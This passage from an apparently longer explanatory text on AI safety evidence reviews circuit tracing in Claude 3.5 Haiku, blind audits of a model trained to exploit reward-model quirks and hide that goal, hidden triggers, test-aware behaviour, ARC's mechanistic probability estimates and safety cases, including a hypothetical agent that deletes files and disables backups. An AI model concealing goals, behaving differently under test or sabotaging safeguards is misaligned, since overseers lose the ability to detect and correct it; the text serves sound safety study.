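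Large networks have too many connections to test by hand. One automatic method overwrites connections one at a time and runs the model separately for each. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effects of all the connections from two forward passes and one backward pass through the network. It assumes that effects grow in proportion to the size of the change, so researchers still have to check the important connections directly.

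### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could produce the same answer by identifying Texas as the state and then retrieving its capital, or by having memorised a similar sentence.

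Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the model's intermediate results using 30 million artificial units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable concept. The researchers substitute the features for the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, but keep the original attention, which moves information between tokens. Where the features fail to reproduce the model's numbers, the researchers add a correction, called an error node, so that the totals match exactly for the prompt being studied. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in detail.

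With attention held fixed, the input to a feature t is a simple sum over everything that feeds into it:

input to t = Σ aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activity of an earlier feature s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. If a Texas feature had an activity of 5 and a connection of strength 0.6 to a feature for saying "Austin", it would contribute 3. An attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow. The researchers removed the minor nodes, labelled the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and grouped similar ones by hand.

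The main route in the graph for the Dallas prompt has four steps:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city.
3. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that favour saying "Austin".
4. Those features raise the probability of "Austin" as the next token.

The graph also contains direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features, so a shortcut runs alongside the two-step route.

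Because the graph describes the replacement network, the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most convincing test, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Damage to a network can cause many different wrong answers, so it is unlikely to explain why the model named the capital of the state whose features the researchers had inserted.

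### What the trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter. Even those cases cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the gap on a smaller model with 18 layers. Without error nodes, the replacement network chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. With error nodes included, features accounted for about 80% of the input to the most important nodes. On a stricter score that rewards complete explanations, the figure was 61%. Cutting a graph to a readable size removes about nine-tenths of its nodes and a further fifth of what it explains.

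The graphs predicted the effects of interventions fairly well. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed a feature, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned. But when they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the results were similar one layer later and then diverged as errors compounded across layers.

A larger gap is that the method takes attention patterns as given and doesn't explain them. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, and it correctly picked option B, 1945. In the graph, this answer led back to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)". The graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened through attention. Anthropic's researchers have since extended the method to explain some attention patterns. In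 another case, someone asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people who attack models often write strange prompts.

Cross-layer transcoders can also distort what they do capture. In a toy model whose true circuit was known, they could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step shortcuts, and the training penalty that keeps features sparse favoured this. The direct connections from Dallas to Austin may therefore be partly a product of the method. The Sacramento experiment is good evidence for the Texas step, but it doesn't show how much the original model relies on the direct connections.

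For a safety argument, Lindsey and colleagues say that a failure to find problems would support only a "very modest update" towards believing a model is safe. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and a method detects such goals 25% of the time without false alarms. After a clean result, the chance is

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

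If the method detected 95% of hidden goals, the same clean result would lower the chance of a hidden goal to about 0.6%. The developer therefore needs to know the detection rate, and can measure it only by testing the method on models with known hidden goals.

### Blind audits

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind. They trained a model to exploit the quirks of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model learned about these quirks, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, from invented documents, and its training also discouraged it from admitting its goal. Four teams who knew none of this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

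The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. This doesn't show how much the weights helped, because the successful teams also had the training data, which contained the invented documents. A goal that arose by accident might leave no such documents to find. With only four teams, the result could also be due to chance. If the type of access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with restricted access.

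One team's failure did not show that behavioural methods can't work. In a follow-up, the researchers, who already knew the model's goal, found that it would reveal information about that goal when they had it write the user's side of the conversation. This requires control over the prompt format, which many commercial services don't allow, but no knowledge of the network's internals.

Later experiments used AI agents as auditors, which makes it practical to repeat an audit many times. In July 2025, Anthropic described an agent that used chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools to find a planted hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that direct questions don't reveal. The auditing agent did best with tools that generated varied prompts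 for the model and used only its answers. Tools that examined the internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well on their own did not make the agent more successful. Barez and colleagues likewise report no clear gains for auditing agents from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

These results favour behavioural methods for faults that affect many ordinary conversations. An auditor who asks enough varied questions is likely to encounter a planted tendency such as flattery, but not a behaviour that depends on a secret password. Looking inside the model may help more if a goal leaves a trace there even when it isn't affecting the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found such a trace in a model with a hidden goal like the one in Marks's experiment. Features representing the quirks of reward models were active in every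 user-assistant conversation. But the researchers knew about the goal in advance, so the finding doesn't show that they would have picked out those features from millions of others without that knowledge.

Some of the strongest results of 2026 use a model's internals to give early warning of misalignment. Barez and colleagues describe research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. Internal features associated with the problem sometimes revealed it before behavioural tests did. In other work, researchers used activations measured before a round of further training to predict how well aligned the model would be afterwards. Both methods can help a developer decide whether to stop a training run, though neither requires a full account of how the misbehaviour arises. Newer tracing methods also find small but faithful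 circuits for individual prompts in ordinary, complicated language, whereas earlier ones mostly dealt with artificial tasks.

### When several explanations fit the same network

Suppose the coding agent has learned not to empty junctions, and its network has two pathways for detecting them. One detects the flag that marks a folder as a junction, and the other detects the folder names that the test writers happened to use. Either pathway is enough to prevent a deletion.

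| Pathways left working | Result in the tests |
|---|---|
| Both | No deletion |
| Flag pathway only | No deletion |
| Name pathway only | No deletion |
| Neither | Deletion |

A researcher who isolates the flag pathway will find it sufficient and conclude that the agent recognises junctions. A colleague who isolates the name pathway will have equally good evidence that the agent has only memorised some names. Both explanations predict the same behaviour on all the tests, but different behaviour for a customer whose junctions have other names. In this simple case, a behavioural test with renamed folders would show that the second explanation is wrong.

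Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that problems of this sort run through the whole field. They borrow the concept of identifiability from statistics. If P_θ is the distribution of data that a set of parameters θ would produce, the parameters are identifiable if

θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′

Data can identify a model's parameters only if different parameters predict different data. Likewise, if two explanations of a network predict the same measurements, we cannot choose between them by taking more measurements of the same kind. Méloux and colleagues cite exhaustive searches of toy networks that found several incompatible explanations for one behaviour. They also cite networks that kept working after researchers removed parts that had seemed important, because redundant pathways took over. Explanations can also change with the dataset,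 the network's random starting values or small changes to the input.

The salmon in the title comes from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and used a standard analysis to find brain regions that predicted the people's emotions. They tested so many regions, without correcting for the number of tests, that some predicted the emotions by chance. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, an early language model. They gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe could still predict from its activations, better than chance, whether a sentence was positive or negative.

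A probe can predict a review's sentiment from a random network because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives, and a word like "awful" often indicates a negative review. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network computes sentiment. Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on copies of the network with randomised weights, and accepting a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network. For probes, this test removed some false discoveries and greatly reduced the apparent size of other effects.

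They call this a very low bar, and it would not have helped with the two junction pathways, because the trained network contains both. But it does separate weak evidence from strong. A random network would not answer "Sacramento" when someone inserts California, so a specific prediction about behaviour is much less likely to hold by accident than a correlation. Interventions can still fail this test, however. Méloux and colleagues cite a proof that existing methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can, in general, find a match in random networks too.

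A defender of mechanistic work can reply that scientists in every field revise their explanations. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers explained in 2023 what small networks do when they learn group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining things such as rotations. In 2024 a second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team found both incomplete and gave a broader account that covered them. Such revision is healthy in a science, but it is also a warning to developers. Although the networks were tiny and the researchers were careful, anyone who had based a safety argument on the 2023 explanation would have relied on an incomplete one. Méloux and colleagues would accept a simplified model that supports prediction and control, rather than the one true explanation, provided that researchers state its uncertainty and test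 it on new cases.

### Feathers, weather and beliefs

Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede (2026) think that much of this research starts at the wrong level. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, they consider attempts to show that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions by finding internal states that play the right roles. They object that such findings leave rival explanations open. For example, a person may believe something or merely accept it for practical purposes, as a lawyer accepts a client's innocence. Both states guide action, and a probe might detect either. Philosophers tell them apart by changing the situation, because acceptance varies with what is at stake, whereas belief depends on the evidence.

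Two examples from neuroscience show how observing behaviour can guide the study of mechanisms. Nobody would discover that birds fly by studying a single ostrich feather, but someone who has watched birds fly can ask what feathers contribute. Weakly electric fish sense objects through distortions in an electric field, and researchers learned a good deal by exposing the fish to signals that covered the whole body. They did not realise until they watched the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces narrow, local ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

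The argument applies to the claim that deleting $HOME was an "honest mistake". Suppose a probe finds that the network represented the folder as temporary when it issued the command. The model might treat that as a fact, or as an assumption that lets it finish the job. An investigator could rerun the task with a more valuable folder, or with an easy way to check the folder's contents. If the model checks only when the folder is more valuable, it was probably relying on an assumption. Friedman and Duede recommend varying the model's training and standing instructions, its prompts, its tools and the earlier conversation in this way.

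They claim only that internal research is neither the whole explanation nor the largest part of it, not that it is worthless. It is easy to accept that it isn't the whole explanation, but the claim that it isn't the largest part is harder to defend for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, a possibility they mention but leave open. Behaviour across many contexts can also fit more than one explanation. By contrast, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretation, if people could trust it, would be a richer form of evaluation than benchmark scores.

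In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further and recommend spending less on mechanistic research. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect that AI systems, which are also complex, will need higher-level descriptions too. They also argue that nobody can reduce the terabytes of weights in an advanced model to a paragraph without losing the edge cases, where many of the risks arise.

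They also point to the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier, barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. A months-long study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla found components involved in a particular task, but these explained the model's behaviour less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a method for extracting features, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

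The compression argument is strong against attempts to explain a whole model in a page, but weaker against explanations of how a model handles one variable, since these can leave out nearly everything else. Averages over outputs lose edge cases too. Representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, also works inside the network. Researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them to change the model's behaviour. Such an experiment counts as mechanistic by the definition that Barez and colleagues use, so much of this disagreement is about how fine-grained the description should be. Patterns that control a behaviour on one dataset often work less well on related tasks, so coarse methods have trouble with unfamiliar cases as well.

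### From one token to a whole task

All these difficulties grow as the causal chain gets longer. The Dallas graph explains one token. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits also explain single tokens, and that summarising the computations behind a behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains difficult. No established method combines thousands of such graphs into one explanation.

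The labour alone would make it impractical to trace every token of a long run. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, not counting the experiments to confirm it. At one graph per token, an agent run of 50,000 tokens would take 25 to 50 years of full-time work. An investigator could avoid most of this work by first resampling the run to find the few tokens that decided the outcome, then tracing only those. But if ten tokens mattered, and each had an independent one in four chance of yielding a satisfying account, all ten would do so in only about one run in a million.

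Adding up explanations of single tokens would also miss how one part of a run affects another. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones within the network, and the graphs explain attention least well. Between actions, information passes through files and commands outside the network.

A single internal state can sometimes explain a stretch of text. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, it wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The same kind of change had no effect at other positions. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined,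 and a line of verse is much shorter than an agent's task. But if an agent stores a plan in a similar way, one intervention on that plan could explain more than hundreds of graphs of individual words.

### Partial tools or complete understanding

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these limits. Neel Nanda argues for pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing problems that resemble the dangers of future AI, measuring progress on them in today's models, and using whatever works, including methods that don't examine the model's internals. Marks's blind audit is an example, because finding a planted goal is a proxy for finding one that arose on its own. Another example is suppressing a model's awareness of being evaluated to see how it behaves without that awareness. Leo Gao defends ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer the network into circuits that are necessary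 and sufficient. He argues that a deeper understanding should still apply when models change, whereas partial knowledge may not. Since current methods fail strict measures of success, he would begin with looser ones and tighten them as the methods improve.

*The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes the dispute to the lack of an agreed end goal. A developer can set one by stating the safety claim. A pragmatic tool can be enough to reduce deletions, but showing that the network contains no hidden mechanism for sabotage would require something close to what Gao wants.

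Barez and colleagues argue that mechanistic analysis is most needed to identify intentions that outputs don't reveal, to show how a model produces a behaviour, to verify that it lacks a capability, and to support guarantees beyond the inputs that evaluators tested. They point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. A search of the internals has the same weakness unless it covers everything. If researchers find no circuit for deception after examining 30% of a model's computation, there may be one in the other 70%. If they searched a replacement network, the original may contain mechanisms that the replacement lacks. Barez and colleagues also leave open whether anyone would still need mechanistic understanding if developers could guarantee safety by other means.

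Complete coverage is a long way off. Training cross-layer transcoders for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and Barez and colleagues consider the approach impractical for the largest models. Some researchers instead train networks that are easier to understand from the start, for example by forcing most connections to be zero. This lowers performance, though larger networks can recover some of the loss. Training such networks does not help an auditor assess a conventional model already in use. For such audits, Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report exactly what they searched. For example, researchers could write that they found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores.

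## Computing output probabilities from the model's weights

Interpretability researchers usually start from an observed behaviour and look for the mechanism behind it. A smaller group wants to do the reverse and use a model's mechanism to calculate how often a behaviour will occur, even if no test has ever produced it. Where this works, a developer does not have to choose between an output distribution and a mechanistic explanation, because the distribution can be calculated from the explanation.

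A mechanistic estimate is an estimate of an output probability based on a model's weights instead of on samples of its behaviour. Most of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the organisation behind Wu and Hilton's comparison of methods for rare outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other, so its average over all inputs is the probability of a catastrophe. ARC wants to estimate that average with far less computation than random sampling needs, and then train the model to reduce it.

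### Three rare conditions

Suppose an analysis of the detector shows that it returns 1 only when three conditions hold at once, and each of them holds in one run per million. If the structure of the model also shows that the conditions are independent, then

p = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Direct counting would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case, but ARC points out that about 3 million are enough to estimate the probability for someone who knows the structure. Each condition should hold about three times in those runs, which gives a rough estimate of its probability. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability that all the conditions hold together.

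Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent. For the imaginary coding agent, the three conditions might be that it writes a delete command, that the command covers the user's live files, and that the agent has switched off the backups. An agent trying to destroy data would do all three, and so might an agent that mistook the live machine for a test copy. If the conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. At a million tasks a day, that means one disaster a day on average, rather than one every 2.7 billion years.

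Three million runs would expose this extreme case, because the same few runs would meet all three conditions. They would probably not expose a weaker link between the conditions. If something brings about all three in one run per billion, p is about 10⁻⁹, which is still a billion times the estimate. But each condition becomes only 0.1% more common, and 3 million runs have only a 0.3% chance of including one where all three occur. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from analysing the model. Butler and Finelli met the same problem when they considered running several versions of a flight program.

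ARC gives a small example of how such an analysis goes wrong. A circuit takes three random bits and outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each half is true a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because both halves use x₂. A good explanation of the circuit would include the shared bit.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

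A proof would remove the risk of a false assumption. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed that understanding a network can shorten a proof of how well it performs. They trained 151 small single-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right 99.9% of the time.

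Anyone can prove a network's accuracy without understanding it, by running it on all 64⁴ possible lists (about 17 million). Gross and colleagues found much shorter proofs, though these guarantee less:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it checks every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| How the network's parts combine | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how the network finds the largest number | 2 million | 70.2% |

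The second proof uses the fact that the attention step outputs a weighted average of its inputs. For these networks, Gross and colleagues could show that a network succeeds on a list if it succeeds on certain simpler lists made from the same numbers. Each simpler list keeps the largest and last numbers and contains at most one other value, so there are far fewer lists to check.

The third proof also relies on the network's method. The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one lower, and copies what it attends to. Numbers well below the largest therefore have little influence, so the proof can cover many of them at once by assuming the worst case.

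Understanding how the model works saves more computation as inputs get longer. Based on how each method scales, lengthening the lists from four numbers to ten would multiply the work of checking every list by about 170 billion, but the work of the second proof by only about six.

The guarantees weaken because nobody understands these networks completely, and a proof must allow for the worst case in whatever remains unexplained. Suppose a network has 10,000 unexplained parts, each of which pushes the output up or down by 1. If the directions are random, the total push is typically about 100 in either direction, but a proof has to allow for 10,000. In some of the experiments, the actual errors were small, but their worst-case bounds compounded until the guarantee was worthless. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding as a key obstacle to proofs about larger models. Even the 95.3% guarantee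 could not support a claim about rare harms, because it leaves open what happens on the other 4.7% of inputs.

Later researchers have used the method mainly to grade explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies it to competing explanations of networks that learned group operations, turning each explanation into a proof of the networks' accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a test for any causal explanation of a network, because more faithful explanations give tighter guarantees and simpler ones give shorter proofs.

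### The matching sampling principle

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates that hold in typical cases, which is ARC's approach. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic method can estimate whatever sampling can, at least as accurately and in about the same time, if someone supplies a suitable explanation of the network's structure.

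In symbols, M_θ(c, x) is the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a context that selects which question someone is asking about the network. An estimator G receives the weights, an explanation π, the context and a tolerance ε. ARC conjectures that every type of network has an estimator G, and every set of weights an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights themselves, that together meet three conditions:

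- **Time:** G takes at most a fixed multiple of (1/ε²) × (the time to run the network once).
- **Error:** E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − Eₓ[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Varₓ(M_θ(c, x))].
- **Method:** G is mechanistic.

The conditions on time and error match what sampling achieves with 1/ε² runs. If ε is 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs and has a squared error of one ten-thousandth of the output's variance. Without the context c, the explanation could consist of the answer. Because c is random, the explanation has to describe the network well enough to answer many different questions.

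The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an informal rule, which is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, which gives 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations. A first analysis of the weights suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 combinations that someone tries. Sampling would put the average near 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because the analysis gives no reason to expect a 1 on any other combination. If the network always outputs 1, this estimate will be far too low until somebody explains why it does.

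The rule is so strict because the assumption behind sampling fails for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. ARC applies the rule inside the network too, so a correlation between two neurons observed over 100 samples doesn't count as established.

A method that only matches sampling would not help with rare harms. For an event with probability 10⁻⁹ and a budget of a million runs, the error condition allows a typical error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is 30 times the probability itself. ARC hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling will do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones, but the principle does not guarantee this.

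### Explanations that nobody can read

Lindsey and colleagues label features with words such as "Texas" so that people can follow a computation. An explanation in ARC's sense may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible, because only an algorithm reads it. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, Hilton proposes judging such an explanation only by the estimates it makes possible.

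This avoids Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection to short summaries of a network, but it leaves out much of what people usually want from an explanation. A developer might learn that the chance of an unauthorised deletion is one in a billion without learning whether a particular deletion was an honest mistake.

ARC does not require the estimator to verify the explanation. If a procedure produces explanations during training, ARC would instead rely on a guarantee that the resulting estimates are accurate on average over the randomness of training. That is reasonable if someone can establish the guarantee, but nobody has yet done so for an ordinary trained network.

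### Passing a distribution through a network

ARC estimates a network's average output without running the network. It starts with the distribution of all possible inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a fixed function. The usual function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's inputs are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

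The steps are easiest to follow in a tiny network with two inputs:

h₁ = max(0, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂)

output = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

1. The weighted sum in h₁ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and so does the one in h₂. The two sums are independent, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.
2. If a bell curve has mean 0 and standard deviation s, replacing its negative values with zero gives a mean of 0.40s and a variance of 0.34s². So h₁ and h₂ each have a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34.
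3. The difference h₁ − h₂ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.68, which makes its standard deviation 0.83.
4. If this difference also followed a bell curve, the average output would be 0.40 × 0.83, or about 0.33.

The exact average is 0.28. The last step overshoots because h₁ − h₂, which is exactly zero a quarter of the time, does not follow a bell curve. The approximation is much better in a wide random network, where each neuron sums hundreds of terms, because such sums roughly follow a bell curve.

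Wu and colleagues reduce the remaining error by tracking more statistics, called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how a distribution differs from a bell curve, such as by being lopsided. If the calculation includes cumulants up to order K, its squared error in a random network of width n shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n grows, but the amount of computation increases steeply with K.

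### How far it beats sampling

For networks of a fixed depth and width n, Wu and colleagues proved that their best method reaches a small tolerance ε in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, so its advantage grows with width. The proof doesn't cover ReLU, so they tested the method on ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples to find the right answers. With four hidden layers of width 256, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth as many operations. With two hidden layers, the reduction was around a thousandfold.

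The results on rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output became the probability of exceeding 3. Their method used about as much computing as 5,695 runs of the network. Counting how often an event occurs in that many runs gives a worse estimate than always answering zero once the event is rarer than about 1 in 5,700. For events 100 times rarer, about 1 in 570,000, the mechanistic estimates had a typical error below 30%. Counting would need around six million runs to do as well. The mechanistic method stayed ahead of the alternatives until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,700, and beyond that no method did much better than answering zero.

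A serious weakness of the method is that its squared error grows roughly as Lᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth. With K = 3, doubling the depth multiplies the squared error by about eight. At width 256 and eight hidden layers, the version with K = 4 did worse than sampling. Greater width compensates for greater depth, which helps somewhat because large language models are much wider than 256.

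The method also compares less well with sampling when measured by running time instead of number of operations. It still did better than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but often did worse on deeper ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this largely to a small part of the calculation that their software performs slowly, and they expect better software to help.

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a public contest to improve on these methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The first-phase networks also had random weights and were 32 layers deep and 256 wide, according to one entrant's write-up, *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (2026). AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says the ultimate goal is to find methods for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard".

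### Networks that have learned something

A network with random weights has no goals and no hidden triggers, so these methods will help with safety only if they extend to trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the task to a proof by induction. The random network at the start of training is the base case, and the inductive step is to update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

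The second part is harder because the present method keeps only the simplest departures from a bell curve. Training can make a particular complicated relation among neurons important, and a hidden trigger is such a relation. Hilton describes a model that checks on every input whether it is 2032 yet, and misbehaves if the check is positive. Testers can't write news from 2032 that would pass this check, but they could generate articles with random details, such as the name of the president. A mechanistic estimator might then find three neurons that each check one detail, and find that the model responds harmfully when all three are active. It could estimate how often that happens even if nobody had found an article that activates all three.

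The estimator would still have to determine whether the three neurons tend to activate together, which is the three-conditions problem again. The testers would also still have to choose a set of articles in which the trigger can occur.

ARC plans to monitor training and record new structure as it forms, partly because the finished weights might be impossible to interpret. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If training, or a saboteur, scrambled a model's weights in this way, studying the finished weights could not explain how the model works. ARC hopes that finding the explanation during training will take about as long as the training itself, which would roughly double the cost. An outside auditor who received only the finished weights could not use this approach.

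Real inputs are another difficulty, since no formula describes what people will ask a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn about the inputs from samples as long as it analyses the model mechanistically. Training has shaped the model to look good to its developers, and may have shaped it to fool them, but nothing has shaped users' questions for that purpose. This argument is sound for ordinary users but not for attackers, who choose their inputs to defeat the model's safeguards.

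There are few results on trained networks. Importance sampling did best on Wu and Hilton's small trained transformers. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights was trained. Wu and colleagues also trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, estimating its error mechanistically instead of by sampling. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random. Another is that their errors are consistently in one direction, whereas sampling errors tend to cancel out over many updates. As of November 2026, ARC had not announced a method that beats sampling on fully trained networks.

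Long causal chains add to the problem. A language model reuses its weights for every token it writes, and ARC expects networks that do this to be much harder to analyse, because complicated structure can arise in them even when the weights are random. Hilton accepts that a practical method would have to follow a model through whole generated texts and any programs it runs, and agrees that this sounds "scarily ambitious". For the coding agent, the estimator would also need a description of users' computers, since analysing the weights cannot show how many customers have junctions on their disks.

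Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes its programme in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that everything a computation reliably does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, and he gives that less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. For now, someone who wants to know how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems has to run it on some and count the correct answers.

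## Weighing behavioural and mechanistic evidence in a safety decision

Developers have to make release decisions now, long before anyone can calculate a trained model's failure rate from its weights. They must judge what they can conclude from test results, some controlled experiments, logs of internal use and perhaps a few findings about the network's internals.

Companies in other industries set out such a judgement in a safety case, a written argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the nuclear industry in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted it.

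A safety case for the imaginary coding agent might claim that it will permanently destroy a user's files in fewer than one task per 100 million. Three smaller claims could support this:

- The agent deletes files without permission in fewer than 1 task in 100,000.
- Backups fail in fewer than 1 case in 1,000.
- Backups are no more likely to fail when the agent has deleted something.

By the rule of three, 300,000 clean and representative tests would support the claim about deletions, and past records would support the one about backups. The claim most open to criticism is that deletions and backup failures are unconnected. The developer could study the network to find out whether the agent would ever switch off the backups, but keeping them on a machine the agent can't reach would be simpler.

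Real safety cases for AI are at an early stage. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, making the argument hard to state as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

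Apollo Research, an evaluator, has agreed to do work at OpenAI that suggests what such an argument might contain. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess: training gave models no incentive for subversion (covertly working against their developers), strong tests don't elicit it, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The whole argument depends on the last claim, because if a model can plan subversion without leaving signs, OpenAI would see clean tests and logs whether or not the model was planning it.

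### Matching the evidence to the claim

The four kinds of safety claim fail in different ways, so a safety case should state what would show that each has failed.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Assumption | Sign that the assumption has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate under fixed conditions | A large random sample of graded runs | Tasks in use resemble the tests, and the judge recognises the harm | Reviewers of live tasks find a higher rate, or harms that the judge missed |
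| A rate under new conditions | Measured rates reweighted for the new mix, a tested mechanism, or a constraint such as a blocked command | Each rate, mechanism or constraint still holds there | Failures appear that no test produced, or rates vary within one kind of task |
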